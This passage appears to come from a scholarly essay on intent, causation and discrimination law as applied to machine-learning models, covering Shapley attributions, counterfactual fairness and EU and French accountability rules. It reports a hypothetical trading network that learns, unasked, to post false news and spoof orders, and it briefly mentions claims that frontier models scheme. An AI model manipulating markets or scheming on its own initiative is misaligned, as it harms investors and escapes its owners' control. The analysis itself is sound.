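Both versions are in use. The version with independent features describes which inputs the model uses, while the version with the real population also reflects what a person's group reveals about where she lives. A lender accused of discrimination would have an obvious reason to report the version that gives zero.

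The approval rates are strong evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim, and deleting the group column did not change them. The lender could still argue that people in the second postcode repay less often. An applicant could reply that the lender should have looked at individual payment records, which might predict repayment better and allow it to approve reliable borrowers in the second postcode. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about an employer who records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there.

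Intent is still open, because quite different events could have produced this model:

- The builder supplied a hundred features, and training settled on the postcode because it predicted repayment best. Nobody thought about the groups.
- A manager saw the approval rates for each group before launch, disliked them, and went ahead because the model was profitable.
- A manager chose the postcode in order to keep group B out.

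Under the "because of" test, only the manager who wanted to keep group B out committed disparate treatment. But the model computes the same function in all three cases, so no counterfactual, attribution or saliency map computed from it can distinguish them. The evidence of intent is in emails, the list of features considered and dropped, and records of who saw the approval rates and when. If the lender bought the model from a software company, the builder's aims and the lender's are separate questions, and the lender may have known nothing about the builder's aims.

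In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a new defence against disparate impact claims. According to Xiang and Raji, it would have protected housing providers whose algorithms used neither protected traits nor close proxies for them. Disparate impact claims are about outcomes, but this defence relied on inputs, which are weak evidence even of intent. Someone would also have to decide whether a postcode split 80/20 between two groups is a "close" proxy. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas notes that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrying.

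Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* argues that developers must not consider a protected trait if they want to avoid disparate treatment, but have to consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data instead of blocking the trait.

### The case that models make discrimination easier to prove

Kleinberg and colleagues are far more optimistic. They compare models with human decision-makers, who lie about their reasons or don't know them. In one series of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, and afterwards insisted that the others had not influenced them. A manager may be no more reliable when asked whether he would have hired a woman if she had been a man.

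They separate two algorithms. The *screener* scores applicants, and the *trainer* produces the screener from past data. Anyone with access to the screener can run the but-for test on it. People make the important choices earlier, when they decide what outcome to predict, which inputs to use and how to train the screener. After that, producing the screener is more or less mechanical. The authors argue that a court can trace any disparity to one of these choices, or to differences between groups that existed before anyone built the model.

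This argument is very strong for disparate impact. An auditor with access to the postcode model would find its rule within minutes and could calculate each group's approval rate. She could then retrain the model with payment records and measure how much the gap narrows and how much that costs the lender. Judges usually have to guess at such effects when an employer pleads business necessity.

It is weaker for disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an outsider could catch a dishonest builder by retraining the model with the same outcome, inputs and data. If the new model is clearly more accurate, the builder may have tampered with the old one. But the manager who chose postcodes to keep group B out would pass this test, because retraining on postcodes produces the same model. The recorded objective, "predict repayment", doesn't show why he allowed that input and left out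 others.

The paper's answer is that the choices leave records. Suppose a firm trains its hiring model to predict punctuality, which happens to disadvantage women, and says it values punctuality most. If its annual reviews and promotions have always rewarded sales, the explanation looks false. This is a good test, and the judges in the census case used a similar one. But the proof comes from the firm's records. The model only makes the claim to be checked more specific, which is still useful because "we chose punctuality" is much easier to disprove than "she wasn't the right fit".

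Kleinberg and colleagues also hold that a model can commit disparate treatment even if race is not an input, if it favours white salespeople because customers do. That view is hard to reconcile with the "because of" test if the builder asked only for the highest sales and didn't know how the model achieved them. It is more convincing when a firm learns what the model is doing and keeps using it, since the firm is then knowingly acting on its customers' racial preference.

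All of this requires access to a company's training data and other components. The paper states that companies would have to store these and hand them over for testing, and that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than before. An applicant with only a refusal letter from the lender has none of these materials. Some systems, such as those used in online advertising, are retrained so often that nobody may have kept the version that made the decision.

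### When a trading program breaks the rules

Outside discrimination law, intent often decides whether someone is liable at all. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, assumes that machines have no intent, so courts have to look for the designer's or user's. With ordinary software, they can sometimes find it in the instructions. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a trader was convicted of *spoofing*, placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. The programmer testified that the trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

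Bathaee then imagines a neural network whose only goal is to make a profit. It has access to market data and a Twitter account. It learns to repost news stories, some of them false, around the time of its trades, and to place orders and withdraw them. A share price crashes, and the network makes money. Its owner never asked for this strategy and can't say what it is. A court that requires an intention to move prices will find none, because there is no instruction to read and no programmer who can testify about one.

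Bathaee finds the same gap in two other kinds of test. Some rules examine the basis for a decision. A bank that publishes house valuations is generally not liable for a wrong opinion it sincerely held, so if it relied on a carefully tested model, it can say it believed the model's figures. Other rules use intent to decide whether a claim can begin. His example is a judge who follows a model trained on past sentences, in which postcode stands in for race. The judge doesn't mean to discriminate, and the model has no aims. The defendant can show a racial disparity, but under *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that isn't enough for a constitutional claim.

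How badly the tests fail depends on the model. Bathaee calls a model a *weak* black box if experts can probe it and roughly rank its inputs by importance, and a *strong* one if they can't do even that. He admits these are idealisations. Strong black boxes look rare, since anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and watch the output. The rankings for weak ones are also less reliable than he assumes, because attribution methods often disagree.

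He rejects two simple remedies. Detailed transparency rules would burden new companies and might demand the impossible. Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm regardless of fault, works best when that person can foresee the harm and take precautions. He proposes a sliding scale instead:

| | Transparent model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| **Closely supervised** | Ordinary tests of intent and causation | Relying on a model one can't understand counts as evidence about the user's intent |
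| **Largely autonomous** | Relaxed tests, asking whether the builder or user was negligent | Broad liability, with the builder or user bearing the risk of the model's opacity |

If a black-box model is largely autonomous, the question is whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. Where the law requires a justification for a decision, the party relying on such a model would have to prove that the decision was justified.

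Bathaee's diagnosis is too broad, because he concentrates on purpose, and recklessness requires only awareness of the risk. The owner of the trading network might escape liability on the first day. After watching it place and cancel thousands of orders for a month, he would struggle to claim that he had never considered that it might be spoofing. Bathaee concedes that a user who sees such a pattern and does nothing may be wilfully blind. The intent test fails mainly for owners who don't watch what their systems do, which is a good argument for a duty to monitor.

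The sliding scale also replaces intent more than it translates it, because negligence doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. That makes sense when an injured investor wants compensation, but it is harder to accept in criminal law, where intent separates people who deserve prison from people who were careless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar substitution in *Counterman*.

### A formula for intention

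Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to define intention precisely enough to compute. They assume an agent who assigns a probability to each possible result of an action and a utility to each result, and who picks the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if he would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

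More exactly, someone who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if *O* is part of some set *O′* for which

*EU*(*a*) ≤ max over *a′* of *EU*(*a′*, with *O′* fixed as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller part of *O′* passes the same test. Here *a′* ranges over a chosen list of alternatives. The condition means that if he could have had the outcomes in *O′* anyway, some alternative would have been at least as good. He intends a particular result if he also thought it possible and preferred it to the other possible results. This last step protects a surgeon whose patient dies. She meant to affect whether the patient lived, but she didn't intend the death.

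The definition fits the "because of" test well. In an invented example, two lenders both use the postcode model, which earns 100, when another model would earn 90 and treat the groups alike. One lender cares only about profit, while the other also places a value of 30 on keeping group B out.

| | Wants only profit | Also wants group B out |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode model | 100 | 130 |
| Other model | 90 | 90 |
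| Other model, with profit fixed at 100 | **100** | 100 |
| Other model, with group B kept out anyway | 90 | 120 |
| Other model, with both fixed | 100 | **130** |

If profit were the same under either model, the lender who wants only profit would find the other model just as good. He therefore intends the profit, and the exclusion of group B is a side effect. The other lender would have no reason to switch unless both the profit and the exclusion were the same under either model, so he intends both. The formula distinguishes between two people who run identical software and earn identical profits, which no explanation of the software could do.

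However, it separates them by their utilities, which the two sides in a lawsuit would be arguing about. It therefore translates the meaning of intent well but offers little help with proving it.

The definition also covers only part of the legal concept of intent. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis gains nothing from Sibella's death and would have planted the bomb even if it wouldn't kill her, so under the definition he doesn't intend to kill her. A criminal court could still find that he killed her knowingly, like the fleeing driver in *Borden*, if he was practically certain that she would die.

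Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on how someone describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. Because intention is "very much model dependent", as they acknowledge, each side in a court case would want to choose the variables.

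Their definition of blame may be more practical, because it doesn't require intention. The blameworthiness of doing *a* rather than *a′* is

*δ* · (*N* − extra cost of *a′*) / *N*

where *δ* is how much more likely the harm is under *a*, and *N* sets how little weight cost gets. If *a′* costs no more than *a*, the extra cost is zero. Suppose that a trading network has a 10% chance of manipulating a price if nobody monitors it and a 2% chance if somebody does, that monitoring costs 25, and that *N* is 100. The blame for leaving it unmonitored is then 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06. The authors would let a court use the probabilities the person should have had, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. This comes close to Bathaee's question of whether it was reasonable to deploy the system, although somebody still has to estimate the probabilities and choose *N*.

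Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote partly with autonomous AI agents in mind, and their definition could in principle apply to a machine that plans using explicit, stored probabilities and utilities. The classifiers of this period didn't work that way. A credit model has a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, but it reflects the builder's goal. Whether a machine could have aims of its own became a practical question only later, when researchers began to claim that frontier models scheme.

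## 2017 to 2020: three meanings of cause in models, discrimination and liability

Causes looked easier to compute than intentions, because anyone who can run a model can change an input and watch the output. By 2017, researchers were describing models in the language of causation, but people who asked what caused a decision could mean at least three things:

- *Did changing an input change the model's output?* An engineer can find out by experiment.
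- *Did a trait such as race cause the decision?* Race may have affected where an applicant lives and what she earns, so this is a question about the world as well as the model.
- *Did the system cause the harm?* The answer depends on what people did with the output, and on what else could have hurt the victim.

The answers can differ for a single decision. With the lender that approved everyone in one postcode and nobody in another, changing a refused applicant's recorded group has no effect on the output. But if she had belonged to group A all her life, she would probably have lived in the other postcode and got the loan. And the refusal may not have kept her from buying a house, because another bank might have lent her the money.

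### Changing an input

The postcode lender's Shapley values depended on whether the calculation kept the correlations in the population. Lundberg and Lee's theory keeps them by filling in the missing features from people who match the applicant on the known ones. That is hard to compute, so their SHAP software ignored the known features when filling in the missing ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the software was right and the theory was wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP to fit the theory.

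Their simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁

In the population, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The average score is 0.5. An applicant with the values (1, 1) scores 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| What is known | Expected score, missing feature varied independently | Expected score, correlations kept |
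|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the calculation varies the features independently, *x*₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second and *x*₂ adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. If it keeps the correlations, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25.

If *x*₁ is a postcode and *x*₂ is race, the lender could correctly report either that race contributed nothing or that it contributed as much as the postcode did.

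Janzing and colleagues defend varying inputs independently by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Although race and postcode are correlated in the world, an engineer can set one input to 1 and leave the other unchanged, and *x*₂ then has no effect. Janzing and colleagues state that they are describing causation inside "this technical input / output system", not in the world outside it.

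They also ran experiments on linear models, in which independent variation came closer to the right answer. But this assumed the point in dispute, because they defined the right answer as each feature's weight times its difference from the average, which is what independent variation gives for a linear model.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues called the choice a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Two more models show why, one that returns race alone and one that returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Since the inputs are always equal, each real applicant gets the same score from all three models.

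| Model | Race's share for (1, 1), varied independently | Race's share, correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode only: *x*₁ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Race only: *x*₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both required: *x*₁ · *x*₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Keeping the correlations makes a model that uses race look the same as one that never does. Varying the inputs independently distinguishes the two, but it requires running the models on people who don't exist, such as someone with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. A trained model has learned little about such cases, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. A developer can also choose that behaviour deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated against realistic applicants but not against the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

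Another weakness of keeping the correlations is that the answer depends on how many features the auditor lists. If the lender also records a school that matches the postcode perfectly, three features share the 0.5 and race's share falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, although no decision has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason.

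Some researchers tried to settle the matter by adding causal knowledge. Frye and others proposed counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If race affects postcode, race then gets the whole 0.5, even though the model uses only postcodes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but calculates the effect of setting each feature. Race then gets 0.25 if it affects where people live, and 0 if the two are only correlated. So race's share in the same model can be 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the method and the assumed causal link.

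A lawyer probably doesn't need to choose between these numbers. Changing the race field is a more direct test of whether the model uses it, though this test too can involve people unlike any in the data. The approval rates show whether the lender refuses one group more often. The Shapley values mix these two questions.

Kommiya Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, adopted the lawyers' but-for test for features and compared it with Halpern's looser idea of an *actual cause*, which requires only that changing the feature would matter under some setting of the other features. Their example is a model that says yes when

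0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ ≥ 0.5

If all three features are 1, the total is 0.6. Only *x*₁ is a but-for cause, because removing either of the others still leaves 0.5. But all three are actual causes, since *x*₂ would be decisive if *x*₃ were 0, and vice versa. The looser definition counts both late rent and a low bank balance as causes, as courts do with the stabbing and the shooting, but it also counts minor factors.

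On three datasets about income and credit, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. In a hospital model with more than 200 features, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME ranked patients' main complaints highest, and a counterfactual method picked triage information. A patient's lawyer might suspect discrimination after seeing only the SHAP result, but not after seeing only the LIME result. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that even an exact Shapley value can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

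### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked about the world. A decision is fair to someone, they proposed, if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. The formal condition is

P(*Ŷ*_{A←a}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*_{A←a′}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other group *a′*. Here *A* is the protected trait, *X* is the rest of the person's record, *Ŷ* is the model's prediction, and *U* stands for background factors that nobody observed. The subscript *A*←*a′* means "if *A* had been *a′*".

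Checking the condition requires a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on the others. The analyst uses the person's record to estimate her background factors, switches her group, and recalculates everything her group affects, including the prediction. So if race affects where people live, switching her race can also change her postcode.

One of their examples is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A price based on colour alone overcharges them, and leaving race out of the model causes the problem. With linear equations, adding race as an input removes the overcharge, because the model can then discount the preference for red cars that has nothing to do with accidents.

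#### The unobservable part

The postcode lender example shows how much the condition depends on assumptions. In it, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the approved postcode. If group membership affects where people live, what is the chance that the lender would have approved a refused member of group B had she been in group A?

| Assumption about where she would have lived | Chance of approval |
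|---|---|
| Everyone who reaches the approved postcode as a member of B would also reach it as a member of A | 75% |
| Her postcode in one group says nothing about her postcode in the other | 80% |
| Everyone refused as a member of B would be approved as a member of A | 100% |

All three assumptions fit the same population figures, and no survey could show which is right, because each person is observed in only one group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, and would treat them as conjectures open to revision.

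The number varies between rows, but the lender fails the test in all of them because her actual chance was zero. A different causal diagram can change that verdict. If family background affects both group and postcode, and group has no effect on postcode, then switching her group leaves her address the same and the lender passes. Kusner and colleagues answer that whatever causes a protected trait should normally count as protected too. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement about fairness that cannot be derived from data.

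#### The law school example

Their main test used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, admission test scores, race and sex. They thought race and sex had biased all the grades and scores, so a fair model couldn't use them directly. One fair model estimated a hidden quantity called "knowledge" that was independent of race and sex. The other subtracted the part of each grade or score that race and sex predicted, and used what was left.

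| Model | What it uses | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, test scores, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and test scores | 0.894 |
| Fair, hidden knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, subtraction | Grades and scores minus the part predicted by race and sex | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than the full model's, an increase many law schools might accept. To check fairness, the researchers used the hidden-knowledge model to generate versions of students with a different race or sex. Changing race altered the full model's predictions and, less so, the unaware model's, while changing sex made little difference. Those two models are therefore unfair if the hidden-knowledge model is true, which the data can't establish. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied counterfactuals that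 don't intervene on race to the same survey, and found that this can change which models count as fair.

#### A conflict with the legal test

US courts ask a different counterfactual question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case on sex discrimination at work, the U.S. Supreme Court described a similar test, which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025).

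The subtraction model can satisfy Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness and still fail the courts' test. Suppose, to simplify, that the average test score is 35 in racial group A and 30 in racial group B. A student from group B who scores 33 is 3 points above her group's average, so the model ranks her ahead of a student from group A who scores 37, only 2 points above theirs. If an auditor changes only her recorded race, her 33 becomes 2 points below average and she drops in the ranking, so the model fails the courts' test. The unaware model passes that test but fails counterfactual fairness.

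So counterfactual fairness is a poor translation of disparate treatment and is better understood as a proposal for correcting earlier disadvantage. After *Ricci*, a US employer would need legal advice before adopting it. Discrimination law also goes beyond the but-for test, because Title VII forbids an employer to let race or sex be a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors motivated it too.

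### Whether anyone can switch a person's race

Both kinds of counterfactual assume that someone could change a person's race, at least on paper, without changing what race means. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejected that assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white make-up to see how New York would treat him as a white man.

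Kohler-Hausmann argues that slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs made race what it is in the United States, and made skin colour and names into signs of it. An analyst who strips out neighbourhood, schooling and wealth to find the effect of "race alone" is left with only the signs. This objection would stand even if changing someone's race were practical. On this view, discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*, which both describes an act and judges it, as "cowardly" does. Detecting it therefore depends on some view of what race is and what fairness requires.

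Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal diagrams. They use a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which found that 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework Kusner and colleagues use, draws one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. He treats the arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination and measures it by holding department fixed.

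That calculation requires *modularity*, the ability to change one arrow in the diagram without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this is possible when a category's supposed effects are part of what the category is. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a Jewish temple, a modular diagram would treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same other effects, which is absurd. They think sex works similarly. Being a man or a woman applying to university currently means, in part, living with the association of mathematics with men, and a world without that association would have different categories.

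They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. If an applicant's earlobes were different, the decision would be too, so earlobes pass the but-for test. The decision is unfair, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that matters legally, because society doesn't rank people by their earlobes.

The earlobe example is a convincing objection to the view that the but-for test *defines* discrimination. It matters less to a court applying a statute, because the legislature has already named race and sex as protected traits and the judge doesn't need the test to explain why they are special.

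#### Replies

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Other defenders replace race with something easier to change, such as the decision-maker's *perception* of race, which Greiner and Rubin proposed studying in 2011. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

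Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, prefers to analyze discrimination through signals of race, such as names. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This approach works even if race is a social construction, and it doesn't require knowing what each member of a hiring committee perceived. Weinberger adds that someone turned down for a job last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race.

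Mossé and colleagues try to keep race itself as a cause by comparing it to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is red. Nobody can change the red without changing the crimson, but red is still a cause because it is a more general description of the same fact. Race could likewise be a general description of many particular social facts. The analyst then has to list which facts make up race, and the verdict on whether discrimination occurred depends on that list.

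These replies defend experiments like the résumé one better than they defend counterfactual fairness. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can be evidence of discrimination, and says they are persuasive because of a shared conviction that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. The disagreement about these experiments is largely over how to interpret them. Counterfactual fairness, however, requires the whole alternative life that Weinberger sets aside, with a different address, schooling and test scores.

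A model with a field for race is in some ways easier to test than an employer. An auditor can change exactly that field, and the result is a fact about the model whatever race turns out to be. Deciding what to hold fixed still requires a moral judgment. *Path-specific* methods, for example, trace the effects of race along each arrow in a diagram and keep only those that someone has marked as fair (Phenomenal World, 2019). In the Berkeley case, that person would have to decide whether women's choice of department is a fair reason for admitting fewer of them, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

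### Causing harm

A person who sues over an injury has to prove more than a fact about the model's inputs. In a hypothetical case, a nurse forgets to enter a blood test result for a man with chest pain. The hospital's model scores him at 0.18, but would have scored him at 0.31 with the result entered. The hospital, which admits patients who score at least 0.20, sends him home, and he dies.

An engineer can prove beyond doubt that the model would have recommended admission but for the missing result. The patient's family also has to show that the doctor would have followed the higher score and that admission would have saved the patient. If prompt treatment saves only 40% of such patients, an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail, as the widow's did in *Barnett*.

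The court may also need a counterfactual that nobody can run on this model. In a negligence claim, the court compares what the defendant did with what a careful defendant would have done. If the family complains that the software company never tested the model on incomplete records, the court has to ask how a properly tested model would have scored him, and such a model may not exist. If they complain that the hospital shouldn't have used the model at all, the court has to ask what its doctors would have decided without it, and they might have sent him home too.

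Foreseeability is a further requirement, and Bathaee warned in 2018 that it would be hard to apply to black-box models. An unusual input can expose a fault that the builder had no reason to expect. Attributions and counterfactuals computed from the model do not show what a reasonable builder should have expected.

Even the easy part of the family's case needs evidence that the hospital and the software company hold. An EU advisory group concentrated on this problem. Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies* dates its report to 21 November 2019. The European Commission had asked how well existing liability rules, which mostly differ between member states, would work for AI and other new technologies. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019)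 didn't try to define causation in computable terms. It proposed changing who has to prove what. According to SCL's *Liability for AI*, its key findings included these:

- If a technology makes some element of liability harder to prove than anyone could reasonably expect, the law should make proof easier for the victim.
- Products should record what they do, where that is appropriate in the circumstances.
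- If there is no record, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, the burden of proof should move to the other side.
- Compulsory insurance could help where a technology exposes other people to increased risk.

In her slides *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, group member Nathalie Devillier lists the considerations for deciding when to require records: the type and size of the risk, other ways of getting the information, technical feasibility and cost.

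In the chest pain case, a log would show that the blood test was missing, what score the model gave and perhaps whether the doctor looked at that score. If the hospital had kept no log, it might have to disprove facts that the log would have established. This risk gives companies a reason to keep the evidence that victims need, even when nobody can explain the model.

It helps less with the medical link, because even a perfect log wouldn't show whether admission would have saved the man. In *Wilsher*, medical uncertainty made it hard to tell which of five possible causes had blinded the child, so a rule that eases proof only for technological difficulties might not have changed the result. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the group for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing the substance of liability.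 Their criticism is strongest in cases like these, where better records would still leave the cause of the injury unknown.

The proposals had no legal force. In January 2020 a Commission official, Dirk Staudenmayer, told a committee of the European Parliament that the report was not the Commission's official position, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's new product liability rules, which are now coming into application, nevertheless address the difficulty of proof again.

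## 2016 to 2020: what the early accountability rules adopted

The EU's liability experts kept the existing meaning of causation but changed who had to prove it. Most other accountability rules and guidelines of these years dealt with explanations, so their drafters had to describe what an explanation contains. Some used terms that machine learning researchers also used, such as "parameters" and "factors". In a few cases, the dates and drafting histories support the idea that weak explanation methods led to weak rules, but in others they contradict it despite the shared terms.

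### Principles from computer scientists

From 2014, researchers met at a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Thirteen of them wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016), a set of principles for developers. Under these principles, accountability includes an obligation "to report, explain, or justify" decisions. The "or" matters because a company can report its error rates without explaining or justifying any decision.

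They also wanted developers to be able to explain decisions and data in non-technical terms. An automated explanation of each decision might suit some systems, and a directly interpretable model might suit others. They deliberately left terms vague so that the principles would apply widely. In an article excerpted on The Living Library, some of them added that the principle on responsibility was "not a statement about legal responsibility".

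In January 2017 the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, published seven principles in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. The statement only "encouraged" institutions to explain their procedures and specific decisions, but it held them responsible for their algorithms' decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms produced their results.

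Separating responsibility from explanation was one of the better ideas of the period. The law already does this with people, since an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without knowing what the employee was thinking. The separation also stops a company from using its model's complexity as an excuse. The council wanted institutions to record models, data and decisions so that someone could audit them if harm was suspected. The EU's liability experts proposed something close to this in 2019.

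DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and later funded about a dozen research teams. It wanted models that stayed accurate while letting users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. The intended users included intelligence analysts sorting through large amounts of data and people operating autonomous vehicles. They would work with the system and want it to succeed, whereas a refused borrower may want to show that its decision was wrong. DARPA's funding encouraged research on explanations for users, though the agency made no rules for lenders or public authorities.

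### France: parameters and their weighting

In October 2016, the French parliament required public authorities to explain decisions about individuals that they base on algorithms. Under the Digital Republic Act, an authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, give them the rules the algorithm follows and the main features of how it was applied. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act also covers decisions in which the algorithm only assisted an official.

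A decree of March 2017 lists what the authority must provide, in intelligible form (Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017)):

- how, and how far, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- its parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, applied to the person's own situation;
- the operations it carried out.

This works very well for a points formula. If a French authority had used the scorecard that gave the credit applicant 50 points, it would have had to show her the whole sum, 40 + 18 + 12 − 20. She could then have made her own comparisons, whereas a US lender chooses whom to compare an applicant with.

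The wording fits a neural network badly, because a network can have millions of weights and none of them is the weight of "income". An authority that wanted to give one number per input would need an attribution method, and would again have to choose a baseline.

The decree also exempts secrets protected by law, and an authority that doesn't answer within a month counts as having refused. Even so, Kirat and colleagues report that the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation drew little attention in France. French law gave people a right to an explanation of their own case, however the GDPR was interpreted.

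In 2018, parliament allowed authorities to make more decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm might change its own rules, so that the administration would no longer know which rules it had applied. Conseil constitutionnel (2018), the decision of France's constitutional court, upheld the law but read strict conditions into it:

- If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone.
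- An authority that hears an administrative appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm again.
- The authority must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision.

Under the condition on secrecy, an authority may not use an algorithm if trade secrecy prevents it from explaining the algorithm to the citizen. Normally, the authority could still use the algorithm and the citizen would go without an explanation.

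Kirat and colleagues think the condition on self-revising algorithms seems to limit the use of deep learning. The limit may be narrower than they think, because a network that engineers train once and then freeze doesn't revise itself while in use, and the authority can validate each new version. The duty to explain in detail is probably the greater obstacle, because a list of SHAP values is not a detailed account of how a network handled someone's file.

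The court therefore kept the legal idea of giving reasons and placed conditions on the use of machines. But these conditions apply only to fully automated decisions, so an authority can avoid them by having an official make the final decision.

In April 2020, in a case brought by a students' union, the court also let third parties obtain a report on the criteria universities used to select applicants and how far an algorithm was involved. This partly addresses Edwards and Veale's point that bias may show up only across many decisions.

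### The European Union: explicability and main parameters

In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines with four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". As Kirat and colleagues quote it, the group wanted decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. It recognised that people need this information to contest a decision, but accepted that it is not always possible to say which combination of inputs produced an output. For those cases it suggested other measures, such as traceability and audits.

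In its voluntary guidelines, the group thus treated an explanation as an account of inputs, as Goodman and Flaxman had in 2016. When such an account wasn't available, the group turned to records of how people had built and used the system.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own recommendation in 2019. Under it, people harmed by a system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about "the factors, and the logic" behind it. The phrase combines a term from US credit law, "factors", with one from European data protection law, "logic". Both terms are decades old.

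One EU rule of 2019 was binding. Regulation 2019/1150 requires online marketplaces and search engines to tell businesses the "main parameters" that determine their ranking, and the relative importance of each. Bibal and colleagues read "parameters" as a model's features. They suggest that a company with a black-box model could meet such a duty with importance scores, for instance by disturbing one input at a time and measuring the effect. They sort explanation duties into four levels:

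| What the organisation must provide | Example |
|---|---|
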